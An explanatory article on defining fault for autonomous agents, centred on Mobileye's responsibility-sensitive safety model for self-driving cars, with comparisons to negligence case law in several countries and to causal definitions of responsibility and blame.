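# Defining fault for AI agents through assumptions about how other agents behave

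## What does it mean to define safety as not being at fault?

Fault-based safety is a way of specifying how an autonomous system must behave around other agents it does not control. An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it observes, such as a human driver, a self-driving car or a piece of software. A specification states what an agent must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether the agent does it. A fault-based specification allows that harm may occur, and requires only that the agent meet its own duties as long as the others behave within stated limits. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, developed the idea for cars in 2017, drawing on the law of negligence. The same problem arises for language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions and carry them out by sending messages and calling software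 tools.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can ever follow it. A car surrounded by other cars on a highway has no such action available. If a neighboring car swerves into it, its driver cannot avoid a collision by braking, accelerating or steering. Forbidding cars from getting into this situation would be impractical because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid it would have to stay in the parking lot.

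### Three promises

A developer could promise three things about a car like this: that no harm will occur, that harm will be rare, or that the car will never be at fault. The highway picture rules out the first.

Promising that harm will be rare is closer to what most people mean by safety, and a rate of harm includes every victim, whoever caused the crash. But a low rate is hard to prove. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in the United States at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or $10^{-6}$ per hour, and suppose that society will want machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-9}$ by driving would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 mph. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than a century to do it.

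Even that much driving would prove less than it seems to. If a car has a fatal accident with probability $p$ in each hour, the chance that it completes $1/p$ hours without one is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.14,$$

and for small $p$ the true value is nearer 0.37. So a car that is not good enough has a fair chance of finishing the test with a clean record. Any change to the planning software also sends the count back to zero, since other drivers react to what the car does and may react differently to the new version. Simulation runs into the same difficulty. A simulator can match reality for one way of driving and still miss how people respond to some odd maneuver that the next version makes very rarely.

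This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but statistics are still needed. The same paper keeps the $10^{-9}$ target for perception errors, which, according to the paper, could be checked offline on about $10^5$ hours of recorded driving. It replaces only the statistical guarantee about the car's decisions.

The paper instead promises that the car will never be at fault. Being at fault means failing to meet one's own duties under a stated rule, so an agent can be part of the cause of a harm without being at fault. The surrounded car is part of the cause of the collision in the ordinary sense, because the collision would not have happened if the car had stayed at home, but its driver broke no duty. The paper confuses the two when it states its goal as a car that is never part of the "cause" of an accident, where "blame" would be more accurate.

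### The conditional form

Written out, the promise never to be at fault says that an assumption implies a guarantee:

$$A \Rightarrow G$$

A requirement of this form is a conditional specification. For example, a courier might promise that if someone is at home between nine and noon, the parcel will be delivered to them by noon. The assumption, that someone is at home, is up to the customer, and the guarantee, delivery by noon, is up to the courier. If the customer goes out and no parcel arrives, the courier has still kept the promise. The courier breaks it only if someone is at home during those hours and the parcel doesn't arrive by noon.

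A conditional specification is satisfied whenever its assumption is false, whatever the agent does. A courier who must deliver a parcel if someone is home could throw it away when nobody is home and still satisfy the specification. Anyone who writes a conditional specification therefore has to decide separately what the agent must do when others violate the assumptions. Mobileye's model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one.

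On the road, the assumption is a set of bounds on behavior, such as the hardest braking a driver expects from the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the matching guarantee, that a driver who responds to danger as their rules require will not hit the car ahead, provided that car neither reverses nor brakes harder than the bound. If it brakes harder, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash.

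The driver behind cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, so someone has to choose a maximum braking rate to assume. A high rate will seldom be exceeded, but it makes for very defensive driving. If the assumed rate were infinite, the driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. A low rate lets cars travel closer together, but cars in front will exceed it more often, and the safety guarantee does not hold when they do. The paper proposes that regulators set the values.

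Another advantage of conditional guarantees is that they can combine to prevent all accidents. If all road users follow the rules and stay within the bounds that the others assume, then every assumption is true, every guarantee holds and there are no accidents. The paper calls this "utopia". One car acting alone cannot achieve absolute safety, but a whole population of cars could in principle achieve it with these modest guarantees, if everyone took part.

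### What the law lets a driver assume

Negligence law has long used promises of this kind. Its basic idea is the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one formal interpretation of that duty. They argue that human drivers already make "reasonable" assumptions about the worst that others might do, since nobody could drive if they had to allow for the true worst case.

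In *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)*, a case about a 12-year-old girl hit by a car at a pedestrian crossing, Ambrose (2024) set out the tests that English judges use. Drivers must take as much care as a reasonably careful driver with common sense and some experience of how pedestrians, especially children, are likely to behave. They must take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, meaning a real risk that such a driver would have noticed. They need not take extraordinary precautions against a mere possibility that would not have occurred to such a driver. Ambrose also repeated an appeal judge's warning that courts, with hindsight and plenty of time, can inflate the duty until it looks "more like a guarantee of the claimant's safety". That is close to the engineers' distinction between promising no harm and promising no fault.

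English judges, though, are wary of the engineers' next step, which is to turn the standard of care into a formula. Coulson (2009), in *Stewart v Glaze*, relied on the same warning and added that a court should not turn expert evidence on matters such as reaction times and stopping distances into "a fixed framework or formula" for judging a driver. RSS is such a formula. A court could find negligence even though a car satisfied it exactly, or find none even though the car violated it. Its designers therefore have to show case by case whether it matches the law. The hardest part to justify is the assumption about how others will behave, because legal systems disagree about how much misconduct a careful person must expect.

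The principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) in German traffic law lets road users who obey the rules rely on others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless the visible situation suggests otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set out limits to the principle in a case about a man who ran across a bridge at night and collided with a car. The lower court had cleared the driver, reasoning that a driver need not expect a pedestrian to continue past the center line when a car is already close. On that view, the driver had no duty to react until the man crossed the line, and by then it was too late to stop.

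The BGH's *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023) set that decision aside and sent the case back. The BGH agreed that a driver need not expect an adult to step out just in front of the car, or a pedestrian who has paused in the middle of the road to set off again without warning. But this man was running and had not paused, and the lower court had found no sign that he had seen the car. The driver therefore had to allow for the chance that the man would keep going, even though doing so broke the man's own duty to watch for traffic. The man accepted half the blame.

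Drivers also cannot rely as much on children, older people and people who need help to behave correctly, although the lower court thought that even here there must be some concrete sign of trouble. A road sign can be enough. The DGUV's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen*, a notice from the German accident insurers' association, reports a 1993 ruling that drivers who pass a "children" warning sign must expect children to step suddenly into the road and must be ready to brake. The BGH similarly limited pedestrians' trust in another ruling that the DGUV reported, holding that even someone on a protected crossing may not blindly trust drivers to stop and must at least glance briefly each way.

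The English approach starts from experience. Its best-known case is *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), in which a London bus hit Annie Upson on a crossing in Baker Street. The lights were in the bus's favor, and a taxi at the curb hid her and the bus from each other. Commercial Motor's *Passing Comments* (1947), a column in a British trade magazine, described the question before the Court of Appeal as whether a driver may assume that pedestrians will obey traffic lights. One of the judges, the Master of the Rolls, sided with the driver, but the majority found for Upson, and the House of Lords later did too.

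Later courts have taken from *Upson* the broad principle that a prudent person guards against the negligence of others where experience shows it to be common. According to Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*, the decision itself rested more narrowly on a 1941 regulation that required drivers to approach a crossing slowly enough to stop, unless they could see that nobody was on it. One of the judges also noted that pedestrians had no legal duty to wait for the lights. So a driver who assumed the crossing would be empty was relying on other people's prudence, and the law did not support that reliance.

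Not everyone liked the result. Hansard (1949), the record of debates in the British Parliament, records a speaker in the House of Lords protesting that nobody had suggested the bus driver was speeding or "in any way to blame". After another ruling against London's buses, the Commercial Motor editorial *Safety Run Wild* (1959) complained that a duty to anticipate the folly of others would bring main-road traffic to a halt, which is the parking-lot argument that Mobileye's engineers made 58 years later.

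Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute writes for courts, conduct can lack reasonable care when it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of the injured person or a third party. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives an easy case in which Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, whom he knows to be drunk, and Duncan runs Petra down. Owen is careless because he ignored what Duncan was likely to do.

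Goldberg and Zipursky accept that result. They object that section 19, combined with the neighboring sections, makes another person's wrongdoing matter only insofar as it was predictable. They imagine a badly made car that stalls on a railway line, where either the engineer of an approaching train hits it out of malice or a sinkhole swallows it. Under the Restatement, the manufacturer is not liable in either case because nobody could have foreseen what happened, and the engineer's malice as such plays no part. By the same logic, a fertilizer company that knows terrorists can make bombs from its product could owe damages to the victims of a bombing. A federal appeals court rejected such a suit in 1999, and Goldberg and Zipursky read this and similar decisions as evidence that the Restatement goes further than the courts do.

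The Restatement distinguishes crime from carelessness only by how likely each is. An opinion from the Supreme Court of Iowa (2013) quotes its comment that the prospect of criminal conduct is "significantly lower" than that of negligent conduct.

### What others ought to do, or what they are likely to do

The bounds in a conditional specification can therefore describe what others ought to do or what they are likely to do, and these can differ greatly. In *Damian Thomas Sip v Adrian Marsh & Anor* (Soole, 2025), a van pulled out of a side road in Chichester in front of a motorcycle. The speed limit was 20 mph, but the van driver knew that people often did 30 or 40 there. The motorcyclist was doing at least 60 when he braked. Soole held that the van driver had no reason to expect such a speed and was not liable.

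The choice of bound makes a large difference. A driver waiting at that junction could see up to about 60 meters of road. A vehicle that comes into view at that distance arrives in nearly seven seconds at 20 mph, a little over three at 40 and about two at 65. The van had been in the road for 3.2 seconds when the collision happened. With the legal limit as the bound, its driver had plenty of time to pull out. With 40 mph as the bound, the maneuver was tight, and with 65, a loaded van could hardly have pulled out at all.

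Bounds based on the rules are public and the same for everyone, and they leave the burden of a violation on the violator. But they also let an agent drive into a foreseeable crash without being at fault. Bounds based on actual conduct should prevent more harm, because they require the agent to allow for all reasonably foreseeable behavior, lawful or not. However, somebody has to measure that conduct, which varies from street to street, and other road users have to give way to speeders more as speeding becomes more common.

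In practice, courts consider both rules and likelihood. German judges begin with the rules and turn to likelihood once a pedestrian is visibly running, while English judges begin with likelihood and do not require drivers to anticipate folly that nobody would expect. RSS does not fit neatly into either approach. A driver who brakes as hard as the car allows to spare a child has done nothing wrong, so a braking bound set below that level is a prediction of what drivers will usually do, not a statement of what they ought to do. Once a regulator adopts the bound, it also determines who is at fault when the prediction is wrong.

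## How does responsibility-sensitive safety decide who is at fault?

Under RSS, an investigator decides who was at fault for a collision by working back to the moment when the two road users came dangerously close, looking up what each had to do from then on, and checking which of them failed to do it. Every step is exactly defined, so two investigators with the same record of positions and speeds should reach the same answer.

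Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from five rules of common sense:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't recklessly cut in front of others.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Software can't apply a word like "recklessly", so the rest of the model replaces these rules with distances and accelerations.

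### The safe distance behind another car

The simplest case is a single lane in which nobody reverses. There the driver behind has to keep enough distance to stop even if everything goes wrong at once. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the behavioral bound allows. The driver behind needs a moment to react, and happens to be speeding up during that moment. When the rear car finally brakes, it brakes gently. A distance is safe if the cars don't collide even then. The smallest such distance is

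$$d_{\min} = \max\Big\{0,\ \underbrace{v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2}_{\text{rear car responds}} + \underbrace{\frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}}_{\text{rear car brakes}} - \underbrace{\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}}_{\text{front car brakes}}\Big\}$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking;
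- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the least that the rear car must brake afterward;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the rear driver assumes of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of at most 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car. During the response time the rear car covers 30 m at its original speed, plus 1.5 m because it is accelerating. It is then doing 33 m/s and needs another 136.1 m to stop. The front car travels 56.25 m before it stops, which counts in the rear car's favor. The safe distance is therefore

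$$30 + 1.5 + 136.125 - 56.25 = 111.375 \text{ m},$$

or about 111.4 m. That is 3.7 seconds of travel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that highway drivers often keep much less than 1.5 seconds, so a great deal depends on the values that go into the formula.

RSS distances are cautious almost entirely because they assume that the rear car reacts slowly and brakes gently. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating near-crash scenes to test self-driving cars, treats these distances as intentionally conservative. It compares them with a physical limit, the distance needed if drivers react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars with equal speeds and brakes, that limit is zero.

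Cars that are moving toward each other need a different formula for safe distance. A car might roll backward down a hill into the one behind it, or reverse into a parking space so fast that the driver behind can't stop. It may then be common sense to blame the car in front. In these situations both cars have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of the distances each needs to respond and stop. A car going the wrong way along a lane has to brake harder than one going the right way.

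### When a situation becomes dangerous

On a road with several lanes, cars can be close together without any risk of a collision, as when two drive side by side. RSS therefore also defines a safe lateral (sideways) distance. The distance is safe if a small margin would still separate the cars after both accelerated toward each other sideways for the whole response time, as hard as the bounds allow, and then braked sideways until neither was drifting. The model measures both distances relative to the lane, so a car that follows a bend does not count as moving sideways.

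A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe. Two cars side by side are too close lengthwise but safe if there is enough room between them sideways, and a car directly behind another has no sideways room but is safe if it follows far enough back.

The danger threshold time is the moment when the current unbroken period of danger began. Mobileye's earlier documents call it the "blame time". Each party's duties depend on which of the two distances was still safe just before that moment.

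If the lengthwise distance was still safe, the danger arose because one car closed in on another from behind. The rear car must not accelerate by more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may drive as it likes but must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

If the lateral distance was still safe, the danger arose because a car moved sideways. Both cars must then limit their sideways acceleration during the response time and brake sideways afterward until they stop drifting toward each other. A car holding its lane already complies.

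These limits are the proper response, and they also determine when cutting in is reckless. If a driver swerves into a lane just ahead of another car, the two cars were already too close lengthwise, so the danger began with the sideways movement and only the swerving driver had anything to correct. If a driver moves over at a safe distance and the gap later shrinks until the cars collide, the driver behind is at fault for failing to brake.

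Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies these definitions to the US road safety agency's list of 37 typical lead-ups to a crash, except those with only one moving party. In one scenario, a driver overtakes on a two-way road. If the driver pulls out when an oncoming car is already too near, that driver alone is to blame. If the driver pulls out at a safe distance and the two cars still collide head-on, both drivers are to blame, because both had time to brake.

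### Who is responsible

Under RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if it did not comply with the proper response. More than one agent can be responsible for the same accident. Responsibility does not depend on what the drivers intended or on whether the accident would have happened without them.

An agent that complies with the rules is never responsible for an accident. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, point out that this is true by definition and so is not very informative by itself. If the rules required nothing, no agent would ever be responsible, but the rules would not prevent any accidents. The claim that every accident has at least one responsible party does need a proof.

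The rules bind all road users, but a developer controls only one car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), which uses RSS as a safety test, therefore applies the rules only from that car's viewpoint. The developer assumes that the car ahead will stay within a limit on how hard it brakes, which its driver has a duty to obey.

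Suppose that, in the example above, the cars are exactly 111.375 m apart and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s², breaking the assumed limit of 8. The rear car does the worst its duties permit, accelerating at 3 m/s² for a second and then braking at 4.

| | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the cars at the start | 111.375 m | 111.375 m |
| Distance the front car travels before stopping | 56.25 m | 45 m |
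| Room for the rear car | 167.625 m | 156.375 m |
| Distance the rear car needs | 167.625 m | 167.625 m |
| Shortfall | 0 m | 11.25 m |

The rear car is 11.25 m short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the stationary front car at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. It kept to its limits on acceleration and braking, so under these basic duties it is not responsible. The front driver is responsible because they braked too hard.

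The fifth rule also requires a driver to make an evasive maneuver, if a legal one exists, once the other party has broken its proper response. A legal maneuver must avoid a collision if the other party carries on as it is, and it must end the danger. It must also stay within the ordinary limits on acceleration and braking, and start without breaking the driver's duties to anyone else. The duty applies only when a situation is already dangerous, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't want drivers to have to prevent every accident that someone else might cause. That would force them to drive extremely slowly all the time.

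In the example, braking slightly harder, at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4, would stop the rear car almost 4 m behind the front car. A rear driver who could have done this and didn't shares responsibility with the driver in front. The rear driver is blameless only if there was no legal maneuver to avoid the collision, for example because the vehicle was a loaded truck on a wet road that had cars on both sides and could not brake any harder.

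### Why a compliant driver never hits the car ahead

The central proof in RSS shows that, in a single lane, a driver who always responds properly never hits a car ahead that stays within the bounds.

The proof begins with one episode of braking, in which the cars start at least $d_{\min}$ apart and both behave as badly as the bounds allow. The front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ throughout, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. Because $b_{\max}$ is larger than $b_{\min}$, the front car loses speed faster, so once it is the slower car it stays slower until it stops. The gap may grow at first if the front car started out faster, but once it begins to shrink it keeps shrinking, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The cars are apart at the start, and the formula guarantees that a gap remains when they stop, so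 they never touch.

This step fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. The gap can then be smallest while both cars are still moving, so the formula needs a correction.

The rest of the proof extends the result from one episode to a whole journey, by induction:

1. The rear car starts from a standstill. It may set off only when the situation is not dangerous, so there is no collision before it moves and no danger at the moment it does.
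2. Suppose that there has been no collision up to some later moment, and that the situation at that moment is not dangerous. If it never becomes dangerous again, there will never be a collision, since every collision comes after a period of danger.
3. If it does become dangerous, the cars are exactly $d_{\min}$ apart when this happens. The driver responds properly, and the argument about a single episode rules out a collision until the situation is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
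4. A car that has stopped must stay where it is until the danger is over. Either way, the journey reaches another moment with no danger and no collision so far, and the argument continues from step 2.

An action that looks harmless now might lead, many seconds later, to a crash that is the car's fault. To rule this out by prediction, the software would have to explore a huge number of possible futures. Because of the induction, software that follows RSS only has to compare the current distance with $d_{\min}$ and brake when the distance is too short.

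Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion. They proved it for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving toward each other. They also proved that if the cars start even slightly closer together than $d_{\min}$, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Anyone who wants shorter distances therefore has to change the assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways case for future work because a car can reverse its sideways movement without stopping first, and their proof doesn't carry over.

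The original proof also assumes that each driver knows the other car's speed exactly and immediately. Roohi and colleagues rewrote the rules so that each car sees the others with a delay of up to $\rho$. They argued informally that cars following the rules can then crash, because the safe distance doesn't account for the delay, and said it was unclear how to fix this. Counting the delay as part of the response time would probably fix the single-lane case. Strauss and Mitsch's model does something similar, since a car can go up to $\rho$ seconds between distance checks.

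### Checking one car at a time

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the induction to many cars on a road with several lanes by applying it to each pair of cars separately. If every car makes the proper response at all times, no pair ever collides, so there are no collisions. This "utopia" result also supplies the proof that Roohi and colleagues ask for, at least where everyone can see everyone else and there is no delay. If two compliant cars can't collide, at least one car in every collision must have failed to comply.

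The argument works only if a driver can satisfy all these duties at the same time. In the single-lane example, a car that is too close to the one in front must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and a car with another following too closely must brake at 8 m/s² or less. A driver in both situations can brake at any rate from 4 to 8 m/s². Another car further ahead might require harder braking, but never more than 8 m/s², and meeting the strictest requirement also meets the others. Sideways duties don't conflict either, because a driver only ever has to stop drifting, even with cars on both sides.

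RSS requires very little of the car in front, even when speeding up would prevent a crash, because an added duty to speed up could conflict with the duty to brake. If drivers also had to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, a driver between a braking car and a speeding one would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the surrounding cars together, which takes far more computation, and the proof for pairs of cars would no longer work.

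### The general form of a rule

The same induction works in situations other than following another car. It needs a condition that the driver can check now, and a way of driving that is sure to avoid a collision if the driver starts while the condition holds. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, uses these two parts as the general form of an RSS rule, written as a pair $(C, P)$. The condition $C$ refers only to current quantities, such as positions and speeds, and $P$ is the way of driving, called the proper response. In the single-lane case, $C$ says that the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, and $P$ is to brake at $b_{\min}$ after at most $\rho$ seconds.

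Hasuo requires two things of every rule:

- **Safety.** If $C$ is true and the car carries out $P$ from that moment, there is no collision.
- **Responsibility.** If $C$ is true and the car carries out $P$, the car respects the five common-sense rules.

A car complies with a list of such rules if, at every moment, either one rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a response it began while that condition was true. Hasuo proves that a compliant car has no collisions. The proof takes a few lines because the safety requirement covers every moment of the journey.

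The proof of "no collisions" again depends on other vehicles, because it assumes that they respect the five rules. The responsibility requirement ensures that the car respects the rules too, so that others can make the same assumption about it. This is the conditional specification $A \Rightarrow G$, with the same rules serving as both the assumption about other drivers and the guarantee to them. Hasuo can argue only informally that the car meets the responsibility requirement, because the five rules are informal. The proof of safety also excludes freak events that no rule mentions, such as a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly.

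*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as splitting the claim that there will be no collisions into two parts. The first is that there will be no collisions if vehicles comply with the RSS rules, which mathematicians can prove. The second is the assumption that vehicles do comply, which may be false. This assumption is hard to check for the car's own software because a modern driving system contains machine learning and many numerical routines, which make its behavior hard to prove.

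Hasuo therefore recommends putting RSS around the driving system instead of proving properties of the driving software itself. The complex software drives as long as $C$ is true. A monitor checks $C$, and when it is about to fail, a much simpler controller takes over and carries out $P$. The proof then needs to cover only the monitor and the simple controller, and the complex software can be a black box.

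Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, use this design to specify what a car should do when an assumption turns out to be false. In their example, a car has to pull over and stop at a particular place on the shoulder. One rule gets it there without a collision, assuming the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back on the ordinary following-distance rule. It may then miss its stopping place, but it still avoids a collision under weaker assumptions. Eberhart and colleagues prove both guarantees. A conditional specification guarantees nothing when its assumption is false, and the fallback fills part of that gap.

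The main weakness of the general form is that each kind of traffic scene, such as those with junctions, pedestrians or blocked views, needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo expects that covering all of them will take an enormous effort.

### Right of way

When two routes cross at a junction, one usually has priority, but under RSS the driver who ignored it is not automatically at fault. If a car has run a red light and is stuck in the middle of the junction, a driver with a green light and plenty of room to stop still has to brake.

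RSS counts two cars on crossing routes as a safe distance apart if any of these is true:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind could stop in time even if the one ahead braked as hard as the bound allows.
- The two cars can't reach the same spot at the same time, whatever they do within the bounds.

When the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, their duties depend on what had kept them safe just before. If the car without priority could still have stopped, it must brake and the other may drive normally. If one car was already ahead, the car behind must brake, regardless of priority. If only timing kept them apart, both must brake.

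As a result, a driver who had the right of way can be solely at fault under RSS. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road while a car on the main road still has room to stop, and the driver on the main road doesn't brake. Under RSS, only the driver on the main road is at fault. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the driver who pulled out too, but replies that a self-driving car is never faultless under RSS when people would blame it, because a self-driving car on the main road will always give way when it has to. This reply doesn't cover cases where the self-driving car is the one that pulls out. In those cases, the self-driving car is not at fault under RSS as long as the other driver had room to stop, but many people would still blame it.

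### Pedestrians

RSS treats pedestrians much like vehicles, but it uses different parameter values for them and allows for their less predictable routes. The type of road and the traffic lights determine who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, while drivers have priority on a fast road with a sidewalk.

A person standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. If they have a response time of half a second and accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², they travel half a meter before stopping again. A driver must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person.

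When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, by contrast, the driver may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, and may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the driver has to brake if the car can still stop, and isn't responsible if it can't. This is more generous to drivers than English law was in the *Upson* case, where the bus driver also had the lights in his favor.

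Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider someone running along a street at 10 km/h. They say that a car should not enter the runner's path less than about 15 m ahead, and that if it enters farther away than this and the runner still hits it, the runner is responsible. The 15 m figure appears to be a mistake, because with the values they state, the runner can stop within about 5 m.

### Road users that nobody can see

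Drivers can't respond to road users they can't see. In RSS, the exposure time is the first moment when nothing blocks the view of another road user. The ordinary duties apply from then on, but it is harder to say what a driver should do before then.

If drivers had to assume the worst about what they can't see, nobody could ever turn onto a main road, because a car could always be approaching behind a building at enormous speed. RSS therefore lets drivers ignore two kinds of situation that it calls unreasonable. One is a hidden vehicle whose speed is outside stated limits, which depend on the road and on who has priority. The other is a situation that could only arise if someone had already failed to make the proper response. In return, drivers must not travel at speeds that others are allowed to ignore.

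A child behind a parked car is the hardest case, and Mobileye's two documents treat it differently. The paper lets the driver assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out. German courts don't allow that assumption near a "children" warning sign. Mobileye's later account is much stricter. It starts from a child who runs out at 10 km/h and whom the car's camera can't see until the car is 0.3 m away from the child's path. To be certain of stopping in time, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 m away from the parked cars. Mobileye rejects this as too defensive and proposes a test for responsibility instead. A driver who was going at a reasonable speed is not responsible for hitting the child if two further conditions hold:

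- The driver did not speed up after the child came into view, and braked until the collision or until the car had stopped.
- Between the exposure time and the collision, the car's average speed was lower than the child's.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. While a car is braking steadily, its average speed is at least half its starting speed. So a driver who passes the parked cars at more than 20 km/h and hits a child running at 10 km/h before the car has stopped will normally fail the test. To be certain of never being at fault, a car would have to pass every row of parked cars at 20 km/h or less, although Mobileye says that its definition doesn't hold cars to unreasonably low speeds.

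### A crash for which neither party is responsible

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the permission to ignore unreasonable situations leaves a gap. For example, a yellow car follows a red car on a highway, at a safe distance and at the same speed. Further ahead, a blue car has stopped in the lane, and the red car hides it from the yellow car's driver. At the last moment the red car swerves, and the yellow car's driver sees the blue car for the first time. The driver has to swerve if there is room, but there may be another car alongside. In that case, the yellow car brakes but still hits the blue car.

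The yellow car's driver is not responsible, because anyone following the red car could assume that its driver was responding properly to whatever lay ahead, and a driver doing so would have started braking long before. The blue car's driver had only stopped. The red car's driver did not make the proper response, but the red car didn't touch anything, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can blame its driver for a collision between two other cars.

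They could have closed the gap by making the yellow car's driver allow for a stopped car behind every moving one. At 30 m/s, with very hard braking of 10 m/s², the driver would have to stay at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{20} = 45 \text{ m}$$

behind the red car, before counting any response time. They consider this too defensive for a highway. It is an odd objection, because the ordinary safe distance in the earlier example was 111.4 m. In that example, though, the driver behind may brake at only 4 m/s². With the same values the distance to a stationary car would be 167.6 m, so allowing for hidden cars would still mean following at a much greater distance.

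Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the rules, including those about blocked views, they behave as if they could all see each other. The earlier "utopia" result therefore still applies, and there are no collisions. The proof is another induction, this time on the distance between two road users. Those who are almost touching can see each other. Suppose the claim holds for everyone closer together than some distance, and take two road users at exactly that distance, with a third blocking the view between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it is already responding properly to both. Neither of the two can then dismiss the other as an unreasonable possibility, so each has to allow for the other. The written proof covers only cases where another road user blocks the view. Where a building blocks it, the ban on unreasonable speeds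 seems to serve the same purpose.

After any collision, somebody on the road must have broken the rules or gone outside the bounds, but not necessarily one of the parties who collided. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found a related problem when they translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations. They derived that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that the rules need further work.

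## What other formal definitions of blame are there?

RSS assigns fault without considering what the drivers believed or how much difference their choices made. Researchers who study causation have defined blame in terms of both. Software engineers use a method closer to that of RSS. They give each part of a program a contract and blame the part that breaks its contract. These approaches can assign blame differently for the same crash.

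### How much difference an act made

Joseph Halpern and several co-authors developed the best-known causal definitions of blame. These definitions describe a situation with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that show how the variables depend on each other. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets the match variable to "no" and solves the equations again.

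The simplest test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test breaks down when more agents act than the harm required. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter made a difference, since the candidate would have won 10–1 without them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by changing other people's votes first. If five of the voters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six would have been decisive. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

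$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, and the losing voters have 0. These numbers measure causation and have nothing to do with duties, whereas "responsible" in RSS means at fault. They also aren't shares of a total, since six people can each have a degree of 1.

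The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, which the agent may not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\, r(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the situations the agent considers possible, $\Pr(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to $s$, and $r(s)$ is the degree of responsibility the act would have in $s$.

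Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and the marksmen don't know which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each marksman considers ten situations equally likely. In one of them his own rifle is live and his shot has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the other nine his shot has a degree of 0. So every marksman has the same degree of blame:

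$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1 + \tfrac{9}{10}\times 0 = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

An agent can be fully responsible for an outcome without being at all to blame for it. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, his degree of responsibility would be 1 and his degree of blame 0.

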